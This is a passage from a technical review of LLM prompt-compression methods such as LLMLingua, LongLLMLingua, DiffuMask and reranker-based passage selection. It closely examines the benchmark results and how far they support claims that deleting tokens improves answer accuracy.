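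The classifier is also much smaller than the model LLMLingua normally uses, with 355 million parameters instead of 7 billion (Kummer, 2026, *Prompt Compression in the Wild*). But it still doesn't take the user's question into account, so it deletes "Dave" even when the user asks who set the pressure limit.

### When a predictable word decides the answer

Self-information measures how hard it is for a model to predict a word from the words before it, which doesn't show whether the answer depends on that word. In safety rules, "not" often follows "must", so a compressor may delete it as predictable, even if a model would guess the missing word correctly only half the time. The compressor will also keep typing mistakes, tracking codes and irrelevant names because they are hard to predict.

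One of the compressed prompts that Jiang and colleagues printed is a conversation containing a table of energy values for a radiation beam. LLMLingua changed the entry 0.100E-03, which means 0.0001, to 100E03, or 100,000, which is a billion times too large. Every row of the table has a leading zero and a minus sign in the exponent, so both are easy to predict, and LLMLingua deleted both.

Another prompt contains a puzzle about counting the fruits in a list that also includes a clarinet, a flute and a violin. Compressing the prompt 7x reduced the list to "a blackberry, a a ne a a a a". Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to restore the original. It produced a plausible list of six fruits, but the apple, pear and peach were not in the original, and the instruments were missing. It reached the right total because the compressed prompt still contained "the answer is 6".

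They treat such restorations as evidence that models can understand compressed text, and in one case GPT-4 rebuilt all nine steps of an arithmetic solution from fragments. Arithmetic is unusually easy to restore, though, because a model can recalculate a missing number from the others, which it can't do for a date in a contract or a dose on a prescription.

### What the original tests could show

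Li and colleagues tested Selective Context on news articles, research papers and chat histories of at most 2,048 tokens. They took the model's answer from the full text as the reference and measured how closely the answer from the compressed text matched it. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, removing half of the content lowered the score by 0.023, from 0.909. (The full text scores below 1 because the model's answers vary from run to run.)

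This design cannot detect an improvement, because if distractors in the full text had misled the model, a correct answer from the compressed text would have lowered the score. The reported loss of 0.023 is also not clearly small. In a separate comparison, with randomness in the model's output turned off, Selective Context scored 0.900 at the same level of deletion, and removing content at random scored 0.873. Choosing what to delete therefore raised the score by 0.027, only slightly more than the reported loss.

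The Selective Context paper also reports a loss of 0.038 in faithfulness. It split 200 answers from half-length inputs into simple factual claims, checked them by hand, and found that the reference answers did not support 3.8% of the claims. When 80% of the content was removed, the unsupported share rose to 8.6%, and GPT-3.5 declined to answer 27 of 200 questions, compared with none on the full text. These checks also compared answers only with reference answers, so they would have missed an error that appeared in both.

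Jiang and colleagues used correct answers as the reference in two of their four tests, which makes a gain detectable. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and BBH is a collection of 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered both, with these results:

| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K score | BBH tokens | BBH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, uncompressed | 2,366 | 78.85 | 774 | 70.07 |
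| LLMLingua, mildest setting | 446 (5x) | 79.08 | 288 (3x) | 70.11 |
| LLMLingua, middle setting | 171 (14x) | 77.41 | 171 (5x) | 61.60 |
| LLMLingua, strongest setting | 117 (20x) | 77.33 | 110 (7x) | 56.85 |
| One, uncompressed | 422 (6x) | 77.10 | 284 (3x) | 69.60 |
| None | 11 | 48.75 | 16 | 32.32 |

At the mildest setting, neither the GSM8K score nor the BBH score beats the full prompt's by more than noise, though Jiang and colleagues describe the scores as slightly higher. The GSM8K difference of 0.23 points is three of the 1,319 test problems. Even if those were the only three answers that changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The BBH difference is also about three problems, out of 6,500.

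The 1.5-point loss on GSM8K at 20x compression could also be noise, which makes that much compression impressive. The losses of 8.5 and 13.2 points on BBH are much too large to be due to chance.

Here LLMLingua compressed the worked examples. In the prompts that Jiang and colleagues printed, the problem to be solved is intact, and the token counts cannot include it, since a prompt without examples counts as only 11 tokens. The scores are therefore of little use for judging compression of documents, where the compressed text contains the evidence.

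They also suggest that the examples mostly teach a model how to set out a solution. One compressed example includes the line "bought boxes x0 offters", which is too garbled to teach arithmetic. With a single uncompressed example, the GSM8K score was within two points of the score with the full set.

Badly damaged examples can still be worse than none. With examples compressed 15x by Selective Context, the model scored 44.20 on GSM8K, compared with 48.75 without examples. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 per dozen. The prompt included the full problem, but with the compressed examples, the model multiplied $68 by 36, the number of doughnuts, instead of by 3, the number of dozens.

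LLMLingua-2 also scored 79.08 on GSM8K at 5x, although it chooses tokens quite differently. On LongBench, a benchmark of question answering and other tasks with inputs of about 10,000 tokens, it lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 44.0 to 42.4 at 3x and to 39.1 at 5x. The effect varied widely by task. At 3x, the score on code completion rose from 54.2 to 62.8, while the score on synthetic tasks fell from 37.8 to 21.4.

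The clearest gain in these early papers came from a weaker model. Pan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B questions about meeting transcripts of about 3,000 tokens:

| Input | Compression | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | none | 66.95 | 87.75 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 3x | 76.22 | 86.92 |
| Selective Context | 2.5x | 58.13 | 66.28 |
| LLMLingua | 2.5x | 50.45 | 67.52 |

LLMLingua-2 raised Mistral's score by more than nine points and slightly lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Pan and colleagues suggest that Mistral is worse at handling long inputs, which fits the pattern that Panthi and Abdelfattah later found across 20 models. Shorter input alone does not explain Mistral's gain, because the other two compressors also shortened the transcripts and made its score much worse. They may have removed the same clutter but also more of the evidence.

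This test also favored LLMLingua-2. Its classifier was trained on other transcripts from the same collection, and GPT-4 both labeled the words to keep and wrote the test questions. GPT-4's questions probably tend to be about the same words it labels as worth keeping.

### How good could deletion be?

A compressor's score doesn't show whether deleting other tokens would have worked better. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the best possible result for a given model and set of questions. It describes a compressor by two averages, the share of tokens it keeps (R) and the error in the model's answers (D). The limit D*(R) is the lowest average error any compressor could reach while keeping no more than a share R of the tokens.

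They proved that

D*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [D(x,m) + λR(x,m)] }

Here x is an original prompt and m is a possible shorter version of it. D(x,m) is the error when the model reads m instead of x, and R(x,m) is the share of tokens that m keeps, both weighted by how often x occurs. The number λ is the weight given to length relative to error. For each prompt, one picks the version with the lowest D(x,m) + λR(x,m), then finds the λ that gives the highest value overall.

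Suppose there is only one prompt. The full prompt gives an error of 0.30, a version with 50% of the tokens gives 0.20, and a version with 20% gives 0.50. If the compressor may keep 35% of the tokens on average, the lowest error it can achieve is 0.35, by using the 50% version half of the time and the 20% version the other half. The formula gives the same result at λ = 1. Adding each version's error to the fraction of tokens it keeps gives totals of 1.30, 0.70 and 0.70, and subtracting 0.35 from the smallest total leaves 0.35. If the compressor may keep 50% or more, the lowest error is 0.20, which is better than the full prompt.

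The theorem doesn't guarantee that real prompts behave like this, so Nagle and colleagues ran an experiment. They used strings of four to ten binary digits, short enough for an exact calculation, in which each digit has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral-7B to answer seven kinds of question about the strings. The best possible deletions led to fewer errors than the full strings, but most existing methods performed far worse than this limit.

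One of their strings, 1100111100, shows why methods that ignore the question fall short. A digit that repeats the previous one carries 0.15 bits of self-information, and a digit that differs from it carries 3.3 bits. Keeping the first digit and the three switches gives 1010. This still gives the right answer if the user asks how often the digits switch, but not if the user asks how many 1s there are, because only two of the six remain. In the tests, methods based on self-information did well on the question about switches because the surprising digits were also the relevant ones.

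Adaptive QuerySelect was the only method that beat the limit on the strings for compressors that don't see the question. Nagle and colleagues made it by retraining LLMLingua-2 to take the question as input and determine how much to delete.

They also tested ordinary English, using ten sentences of up to 15 tokens, with four questions about each. The best deletions gave much better answers than the full sentences, with about 40% fewer tokens when the compressor ignored the question and about 70% fewer when it used the question. All the existing methods, including those that used the question, did much worse than even the best deletions made without it.

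These limits are generous, however. Nagle and colleagues found them by trying every possible deletion, up to 32,768 for a 15-token sentence, and scoring the model's answers against the correct ones. A search that large will sometimes find a fragment that happens to produce the reference wording, even if the fragment is no easier to understand. A real compressor also has no correct answers to compare against. The experiment shows that helpful deletions exist for these sentences, but not whether a compressor could identify them in advance.

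### DiffuMask: fewer examples or fewer tokens?

Zheng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DiffuMask*, returned to worked examples, using newer models. They started with a prompt of 32 solved GSM8K problems, about 5,400 tokens long. To create training data, they first dropped whole examples, then tried deleting the remaining tokens one at a time, keeping a deletion if accuracy on 200 problems stayed within 5% of the best so far. This took between 10 hours and two days per prompt. They kept the prompts that had improved and trained a model, also called DiffuMask, to imitate the deletions. It takes about a minute because it marks many tokens for deletion at once.

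With Llama-3.1-8B answering, DiffuMask removed about 80% of the tokens and scored slightly above the full prompt:

| Prompt | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 examples | 5,399 | 76.49% |
| Whole examples dropped by a trained selector | 1,644 | 76.90% |
| The same, then slow deletion of single tokens | 660 | 75.83% |
| DiffuMask | 1,114 | 77.07% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 1,155 | 70.89% |
| LLMLingua | 1,153 | 67.32% |

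DiffuMask's gain of 0.58 points over the full prompt, averaged over 19 test prompts, is about eight more correct answers on 1,319 problems. Dropping whole examples, without deleting anything inside them, already gains 0.41 points. The remaining difference is about two problems, so deleting tokens shortened the prompt by a third without clearly improving the answers.

If dropping examples helps because the dropped ones were bad, a selector trained to recognize useful examples should beat random selection. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts, cutting each from 32 examples to about ten. Accuracy rose from 74.42% to 75.32% with the trained selector and to 75.33% with random selection. In a further test of random selection, accuracy was 75.65% with five examples, 74.89% with all 32, and 73.38% with one. The small improvement seems to come from having fewer examples, and which ones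 are removed seems to matter little. Jiang and colleagues had found that the choice did matter with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where replacing LLMLingua's selection of examples with a random one lowered the score by more than six points.

There is more direct evidence that deleting tokens adds little. Zheng and colleagues applied the slow deletion method to 600 prompts that already had only five random examples. In just 61 cases did the result beat both the five-example prompt and the original. (The 75.83% in the table understates this method, because the 19 test prompts were ones it had failed to improve.)

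Chung, Cui and colleagues (*Selection-p*, 2024) made a similar comparison on nine classification tasks, using Llama-2-7B and 10x compression. Average accuracy was 68.2% with all the examples in the prompt and 62.3% when a tenth of them were kept whole. Deleting tokens with LLMLingua-2 also gave 62.3%, and LLMLingua's token deletion, without its budget controller, gave 62.2%. Their own compressor, which learns to keep the tokens that help a model predict the text that follows, reached 67.4%. Token deletion can therefore preserve more accuracy than dropping examples, though no method beat the full set of examples on average.

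DiffuMask's largest reported gains are on classification, and they depend on a weak baseline. In AG's News, a model sorts news stories into four topics, so guessing would score 25%. Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as guessing, at 25.37%, when given prompts with 20 examples (about 4,600 tokens), and DiffuMask raised this to 84.40%. But an unpruned prompt with one example (227 tokens) scored 80.28%, so using fewer examples would have achieved nearly all of the 59-point gain. DiffuMask's best results beat the unpruned one-example prompts by about four points on AG's News, three on Yahoo questions and one on Yelp reviews.

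Zheng and colleagues also gave the pruned GSM8K prompts to eight stronger models. Five improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from +3.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B to −1.4 for Grok 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.12% to 98.28%, a gain of about two problems. Zheng and colleagues did not report these models' scores with a few whole examples or with none, so the gains could again come from having fewer examples. Models that already solve 97 or 98% of school arithmetic problems may not need worked examples.

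## Deleting with the question in view: LongLLMLingua

A compressor needs the question to separate evidence from distractors, so the Microsoft group behind LLMLingua developed a version that uses the question. *LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version often outperforms the full prompt, which has become the best-known claim that compression raises accuracy. On their project page, Jiang and colleagues report a gain of up to 21.4% with about a quarter of the tokens.

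LongLLMLingua drops whole documents and then deletes tokens from the rest, much as LLMLingua does with worked examples. It gets the probabilities from a small model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but scores documents and tokens differently from LLMLingua. It also gives higher-scoring documents a larger share of the remaining length, can move them to the front, and repairs broken names in the final answer.

### Ranking documents by how well they predict the question

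LLMLingua keeps the documents that are hardest for a small model to predict, which works badly when only one of them contains the answer. When Jiang and colleagues used this rule to keep 16 of 20 documents, the one with the answer survived about half the time. Picking 16 at random would have kept it 80% of the time. The passages that answer common questions may be about well-known things, which a small model can easily predict.

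LongLLMLingua instead measures how well each document predicts the question. If the question consists of the tokens q₁ to q_N, then

score(document) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ P(qᵢ | document, q₁ … qᵢ₋₁)

This is the average self-information of the question's tokens once the small model has read the document, so a lower score is better. (The paper prints the formula slightly differently, but this version matches its description in words.)

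Suppose the question is "Who set the limit?" and one of the documents is the workshop notice from the previous section, "The pump must not run above 40 psi, says grumpy Dave". With the notice as context, the small model might assign the four words of the question 3, 4, 1 and 4 bits, an average of 3. With a lunch menu as context, it might assign them 3, 6, 1 and 10 bits, an average of 5. The notice therefore ranks higher, mostly because it makes "limit" less surprising.

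The method also adds a fixed sentence after the question, "We can get the answer to this question in the given documents", and includes its tokens in the score. Jiang and colleagues say this ties the question more closely to the document.

LongLLMLingua also tests the reverse, scoring how well the question predicts the document. Most of a document usually has nothing to do with the question, so a score averaged over the whole document is mainly noise. With this ranking, accuracy in one setting of the paper's main test fell from 70.8% to 53.4%.

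Like other question-aware methods, the ranking does not screen out conflicting statements. A second notice signed by somebody else and giving a different limit would score about as well as the first.

### Scoring tokens by what the question changes

The next step is to delete tokens from the documents that remain. Putting the question in front of them and then applying LLMLingua's usual rule would backfire. The question makes relevant words easier to predict, and the rule deletes predictable words. Jiang and colleagues therefore score each token by how much the question changes its probability, a measure they call contrastive perplexity:

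s(x) = log₂ [ P(x | question, earlier text) / P(x | earlier text) ]

With invented probabilities for the workshop notice, some of the scores might be:

| Word | Probability without the question | Probability with it | Self-information (bits) | Contrastive score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 5 | 1 |
| says | 1/64 | 1/8 | 6 | 3 |
| grumpy | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 0 |
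| Dave | 1/128 | 1/16 | 7 | 3 |

"Grumpy" has the highest self-information, but the question makes it no more likely, so it now scores zero. "Dave", which answers the question, is one of the two highest-scoring words.

By Bayes' theorem, this ratio equals the probability of the question given the text up to and including x, divided by the question's probability given only the text before x. A token scores highly if adding it to the text makes the question more likely.

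Contrastive scoring doesn't fully solve the problem of predictable words that decide the answer. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's contrastive score cannot exceed its self-information. If the user asks whether the pump may run at 50 psi, the crucial word "not" can score at most 1 bit because the small model already gave it a probability of 1/2.

### Budgets, order and repaired names

LLMLingua deletes the same share of tokens from every document it keeps. LongLLMLingua lets the share depend on rank:

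share kept = τ + δ(1 − 2I/n), limited to between 0 and 1

Here τ is the starting share of tokens kept, n is the number of documents, I is the document's rank (0 for the best) and δ sets how strongly rank changes that share. Jiang and colleagues set δ to 0.3. With ten documents and τ = 0.5, the top-ranked document keeps 80% of its tokens, the sixth keeps 50% and the last keeps 26%.

The method can also sort the documents so that the most relevant comes first. In a blog post also titled *LongLLMLingua*, Jiang (2023) reports that this worked better than splitting the most relevant documents between the start and end of the prompt.

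The last step repairs the answer, because deleting tokens can remove parts of words. "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" may shrink to "Wilhelmgen", and a model that copies from the prompt will give the broken name. A program finds the longest part of the answer that also appears in the compressed prompt. It then looks for the shortest stretch of the original prompt that contains the same tokens in the same order, and replaces the matched part of the answer with that stretch.

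In one example from the paper, the question is when *Dancing on Ice* is on television. The original text gives 2019, the compressed text has "209", the model answers "209", and the program changes this to "2019". However, Jiang and colleagues also note that "209" could be left over from "2009". If a prompt mentioned both years and both were shortened to "209", the answer alone would not show which year it referred to. The repair also happens after the model answers, so it can't help when the model has to compare two dates first.

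### Where the 21.4 points come from

The main test uses the 2,655 search questions from *Lost in the Middle*, in the version with 20 passages. Jiang and colleagues put the passage with the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth place and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat-13B, an open model. These are the scores when the answer started in tenth place:

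| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| Whole documents dropped, about 4x | 69.3% | 57.7% |
| LongLLMLingua without reordering, about 4x | 71.2% | 59.3% |
| LongLLMLingua with reordering, about 4x | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Uncompressed, answer in first place | 75.7% | 68.6% |

The advertised 21.4% is a gain in percentage points, from 54.1 to 75.5. The relative increase is about 40%. Microsoft gives an older figure of 17.1% in its overview of the LLMLingua series, which matches the gain before reordering, from 54.1 to 71.2.

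Dropping whole documents alone gains 15.2 of the 21.4 points. Deleting tokens adds 1.9, or about 50 questions, and reordering adds 4.3. The split is similar when the steps are measured in the order LongLLMLingua applies them. At 4x compression, it first keeps documents amounting to about half the text, then deletes tokens from them. Dropping half the text as whole documents scores 68.7%, so dropping documents then contributes 14.6 points, deleting tokens 2.5 and reordering 4.3.

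Most of the gain therefore depends on finding the right documents, which other tools can also do. Jiang reports that an off-the-shelf ranking model, bge-rerank-large, performed almost as well as LongLLMLingua's own ranker.

On LongChat, reordering matters most. It contributes 7.4 of the 11.4 points, while dropping documents contributes 2.4 and deleting tokens 1.6.

The headline figure also comes from the answer position where GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst on the full prompt. Averaged over the five positions, accuracy rose 14.4 points, from 61.1% to 75.5%. When the answer already came first, LongLLMLingua with reordering scored 0.2 points lower than the full prompt.

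The uncompressed scores for both models exactly match those Liu and colleagues had published. Jiang and colleagues probably reused them, so small differences in setup could explain some of the smaller gaps.

A comparison with the ten-passage prompts that Liu and colleagues tested suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo benefited from losing particular distractors as well as from a shorter prompt. With the answer in the middle, it scored 61.2% on those prompts. It scored 68.7% when LongLLMLingua's ranker cut 20 passages to about the same length, even though the ranker sometimes drops the answer, which the ten-passage prompts always contain. The other nine passages in each ten-passage prompt were the ones a search system considered most similar to the question, so they were probably the most distracting. LongChat showed no such benefit, scoring 58.9% on the ten-passage prompts and 56.8% after ranking.

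### Worse than no documents at all

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% from memory and did worse with many of the compressed prompts. At about 4x compression, its scores ranged from 23.5% to 30.0% with LLMLingua and from 19.5% to 43.8% with Selective Context, depending on where the answer was. Even at 2x, it scored only 37.1% to 42.3% with LLMLingua. Selecting documents with BM25, a standard keyword search, gave at most 40.6% at about 4x.

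The prompt's instruction to answer using only the search results probably contributes to these low scores. A model that could answer from memory may not do so if the results don't contain the answer. In an example compressed 30x without contrastive scoring, the model was asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and replied that it found no answer, although the question is easy to answer from memory. Poor compression can therefore prevent a model from answering questions that it would have answered without any documents.

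### A smaller effect of position

LongLLMLingua also makes accuracy depend less on where the answer is in the prompt. With full prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by 21.6 points between the best and worst answer positions. At about 4x compression, without reordering, the gap was 3.8 points. This gain in reliability doesn't require deleting tokens within documents, because ranking the documents and dropping the low-ranked ones gave a gap of only 2.6 points.

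The gap disappears with reordering because the ranker scores each document separately, so the final order doesn't depend on the original one. Without reordering, LongChat's gap shrank only from 16.1 points to 10.4.

### Reordering as a rival explanation

Jiang and colleagues did not report results for reordering the documents without deleting anything. If the ranker always put the right document first, the full prompt could score up to about 75.7%, its result when the answer is in first place. That is slightly above the 75.5% they got by compressing and reordering. A real ranker makes mistakes, so reordering alone would probably score lower, but this test doesn't show how much of the gain requires deletion.

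Reordering cannot explain the whole gain, because scores still rose from 54.1% to 71.2% when the prompts kept their original order. On LongChat, where the same comparison shows a gain of only four points, reordering could explain most of the improvement.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, ran the missing control on two other open models, each with 7 billion parameters. They ranked 20 documents by LongLLMLingua's method and reordered them without deleting anything:

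| Test and model | Answer in tenth place | Average over three positions | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna | 47.3% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu | 35.3% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 43.6% | 52.5% | 62.4% |
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 60.3% | 78.8% | 95.5% |

NaturalQuestions here is the same set of search questions. SynthWiki consists of paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about fictional people, with randomly chosen distractors, so the right document is easier to find. On SynthWiki, reordering raised Tulu's score by 35 points compared with having the answer in tenth place, without deleting any tokens. This is far more than LongLLMLingua's headline gain. On the search questions, reordering still gave scores 9 to 13 points higher than having the answer in tenth place, but left Tulu slightly below its average over the three positions.

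Hsieh and colleagues also improved accuracy without moving the documents. Vicuna gave more attention to documents near the beginning and end, even after the researchers shuffled them. They estimated this bias by placing a dummy document at each position, then adjusted the attention to offset it. When the answer was in the tenth document, accuracy on the search questions rose from 47.3% to 56.2% for Vicuna and from 35.3% to 43.1% for Tulu. A gain from a compressed prompt alone therefore doesn't show that the deleted text was doing harm.

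### Results on longer and harder tasks

On LongBench, Jiang and colleagues limited the compressed prompts to 2,000 tokens, which shortened them about 6x. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average rose from 44.0 to 48.3:

| Task type | Full prompt | Ranking alone | LongLLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 39.7 | 37.8 | 39.9 |
| Questions about several documents | 38.7 | 41.7 | 43.2 |
| Summarization | 26.5 | 26.9 | 27.4 |
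| Few-shot learning | 67.0 | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| Synthetic tasks | 37.8 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Code completion | 54.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 46.3 | 48.3 |

Synthetic tasks account for 58% of the gain. In one of them, the model must identify which of 30 paragraphs a given summary describes. LongLLMLingua's ranker already does almost the same job when it looks for the paragraph that best predicts the question, so much of this gain may come from the compressor solving the task for the final model.

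Without the synthetic tasks, the average rose from 45.2 to 47.4. Ranking alone gave 45.0, so the modest gain on the more natural tasks came from the other steps. LongChat's average rose from 30.5 to 35.5, with synthetic tasks again accounting for about half of the gain, but its few-shot score fell by 3.8 points.

Scores barely changed on ZeroSCROLLS, a collection of ten tasks with prompts of similar length. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 32.5 on the full prompts and 32.7 when they were compressed 6x. Maintaining accuracy with so much less text can save money, but it doesn't support the claim that compression makes models more accurate.

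The case for token deletion is stronger on MuSiQue, where every question needs several facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 45.8 on the full prompt to 51.2 at 2.3x compression. Reordering accounts for 2.0 points of that 5.4-point gain, and dropping whole documents gained only 0.5 points. Token deletion can keep a few words from a low-ranked paragraph. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues describe, the document stage keeps about twice the final length, so at 2x compression it keeps nearly all the paragraphs.

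The largest gain outside the main test is on LooGLE questions that require connecting distant parts of a long text. The average score rose from 22.6 to 32.1 at 10x compression, with a gain of 15.9 points on finding information but only 1.5 on reasoning. However, the full prompts averaged 30,546 tokens, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo version used for long prompts could hold only about 16,000, so the model can't have seen most of these prompts in full. The compressor could draw on the whole text. Compression is therefore useful for a model with a small context window, but this benefit is different from removing distractors the model would otherwise have read.

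### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores at about 2x on the search questions (with the answer in tenth place and no reordering) and on MuSiQue, and at 5x to 6x on LongBench:

| Version | Search questions | MuSiQue | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongLLMLingua | 70.8 | 51.2 | 48.3 |
| Document ranking ignores the question | 39.7 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
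| Sentence-BERT ranks the documents | 65.7 | 47.3 | 36.4 |
| Token scores ignore the question | 68.9 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| Same share kept from every document | 68.7 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| No repair of the answer | 69.4 | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-2 small supplies the probabilities | 70.1 | 48.4 | 43.0 |
| Full prompt | 54.1 | 45.8 | 44.0 |

The question matters most in document ranking. Ranking documents without it lowers the score on the search questions by 31 points and puts all three scores below those of the full prompt. Sentence-BERT, which turns the question and each document into separate numerical summaries and compares them, does fairly well on the two question-answering sets but badly on LongBench.

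Using the question to score tokens matters less, but without it the LongBench gain almost disappears. On the search questions, deleting tokens without using the question scores 68.9%, about the same as dropping whole documents to reach that length (68.7%). Deleting tokens therefore seems to improve accuracy only when the question is used to choose which ones to delete.

Repairing the answer adds 1.4 points on the search questions, two thirds of the 2.1 points by which LongLLMLingua beats document ranking alone at this length. The repair only restores words that the compressor had damaged, so it does not improve how well the model processes the prompt.

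### Limits of the method

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that LongLLMLingua, like other question-aware methods, must run again for every question, which prevents caching. It also needs about twice as much computation as LLMLingua. In their main test, compressing the prompt about 4x and then answering still took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 4.1 seconds for the full prompt. They suggest compressing for a type of task instead of a single question, so that users could store and reuse the result, but they did not test this.

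LongLLMLingua also warns that the document ranking may fail when the link between text and question is complex or subtle. Suppose an employee asks whether she qualifies for a bonus, and the bonus clause requires three "service years". A definition elsewhere in the contract says that unpaid leave does not count toward a service year. The definition never mentions bonuses and barely helps predict the question, so the ranker may drop it. The model may then wrongly tell her that she qualifies.

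Both target models date from 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble using evidence in the middle of a prompt, so compression and reordering had many errors to fix. Some small open models still have this problem, and *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) addresses it in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. But reordering would not help a model that handles 3,000 tokens equally well in any order, and how much dropping documents helped would depend on how much the distractors still misled it.

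## Keeping whole passages or deleting single tokens

Most of LongLLMLingua's main reported gain came from dropping whole documents. In 2024, Jha and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether deleting tokens inside the remaining documents also helps, by shortening the same inputs to similar lengths in different ways. They used nine LongBench datasets, three each for single-document questions, multi-document questions, and summarization. They gave the shortened text to GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX Instruct.

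### Choosing passages with a reranker

Jha and colleagues split each input into passages of about 128 tokens, keeping sentences intact, and used a reranker to choose which passages to keep. A reranker is a small model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance, here from 0 to 1. Embedding search takes less computation because it compares separate numerical summaries of the question and the passage, as Sentence-BERT does. If a user asks when the Harlow Ford bridge opened, an embedding search might rank a passage about the opening hours of a museum on the bridge highly because the words are similar. A reranker is more likely to give that passage a low score because it doesn't contain the date. The reranker did better than embeddings in these tests, but it has to process every passage again for each new question, whereas a search system can store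 the passage embeddings and reuse them.

Small passages worked better than large ones at high compression. Cutting a 10,000-token prompt to 1,000 tokens leaves room for about eight passages of 128 tokens but only about two of 512, and two are too few if the evidence is in three different places.

With the reranker, some scores rose well above the full-input baseline. Jha and colleagues give three examples, scored by word overlap with the reference answer:

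| Questions | Model | Compression | Full input | Gain from passage selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.75x | 40.72 | +7.89 |
| MuSiQue | Mixtral 8x7B | 4.14x | 18.11 | +7.16 |
| HotpotQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 3.55x | 36.86 | +4.54 |

Jha and colleagues truncated full inputs that were too long for the model, but this probably explains little of these gains, since the average input in each dataset filled only about half of the model's window or less. The examples are single points from curves covering many compression ratios, so they are probably better than typical. Each dataset has only 200 questions, so a gain of four or five points is uncertain. Jha and colleagues also don't mention whether the selected passages stayed in their original order, so moving the evidence could account for part of the improvement. Overall, they conclude more modestly that passage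 selection allows up to 10x compression with little loss of accuracy.

### Keeping more passages but thinning them out

Deleting tokens makes room for more passages. If the plain reranker kept 20 passages, one variant would keep 25 and delete a fifth of the tokens in each, and another would keep 40 and delete half, so all three prompts would be the same length. The variants deleted the tokens that received the least attention from the question inside the reranker.

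Deleting a fifth of the tokens gave slightly lower question-answering scores than keeping fewer passages but leaving them whole, and deleting half lowered scores further. LongLLMLingua typically scored lowest, even when the reranker chose the passages and LongLLMLingua only deleted tokens from them. Jha and colleagues tried eight of its settings on three datasets and found no significant improvement.

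Jha and colleagues tested LongLLMLingua at an unfair disadvantage, because they ran it with GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters, instead of the much larger Llama 2 model its developers used. In the developers' tests, a similar switch eliminated the gain on LongBench. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller loss for the original LLMLingua, about one to two points on school arithmetic. The choice of GPT-2 is easier to defend on compute, because a compressor with 7 billion parameters would have been 16 times as large as the 435-million-parameter reranker.

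The result for token deletion in general doesn't depend on GPT-2, though. Variants that used the reranker's own attention scores instead also did worse than keeping whole passages on question answering. But none of these compressors was trained specifically to delete tokens, and Jha and colleagues did not test LLMLingua-2, whose classifier was.

### Summaries in place of passages

Rewriting did worse than passage selection when a small model, Mistral 7B, summarized each passage in advance without seeing the question. At the same compression ratio, it scored 10 to 15 points lower on MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about reports, legal documents and academic papers. In a further experiment, the reranker first picked 16 passages, Mistral 7B summarized them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered from the summary:

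| Dataset | Full input | Summary written without the question | Summary written with the question | Compression with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.72 | 45.37 | 47.63 | 25x |
| MuSiQue | 26.73 | 33.27 | 33.75 | 58x |
| HotpotQA | 53.50 | 48.01 | 52.23 | 44x |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 24.87 | 20.70 | 25.56 | 86x |
| MultiFieldQA | 54.84 | 44.17 | 47.80 | 28x |
| Qasper (research papers) | 44.48 | 35.63 | 36.27 | 20x |

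A gain of seven points at 58x compression is remarkable. Little of the gain on MuSiQue can be explained by the summarizer seeing the question and passing on an answer, because the summary written without the question did almost as well. In both cases the reranker had used the question to choose the passages, so much of the gain probably comes from that choice.

Summaries did much worse on questions about a single report or paper, lowering scores by seven to eleven points. The near tie on NarrativeQA makes the summaries look better than they are, because the average story has almost 30,000 tokens and GPT-3.5-Turbo could read only about 16,000 of them.

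A summarizer can also learn when to leave the documents out. *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2024) presents one compressor that selects sentences and another that writes summaries. The summarizer was trained to return nothing if its summary would make the final model's answer worse. That protects against misleading documents, but the paper reports much shorter prompts with a minimal drop in performance, so it doesn't support a claim of better answers.

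### When a kept passage needs a deleted one

Passage selection keeps each sentence readable but can still separate facts that belong together. Jha and colleagues' clearest example is their test of database queries (text-to-SQL), where each passage was the complete definition of one table. As the reranker dropped more tables, accuracy on queries that join several tables fell more than twice as far as accuracy on the whole set.

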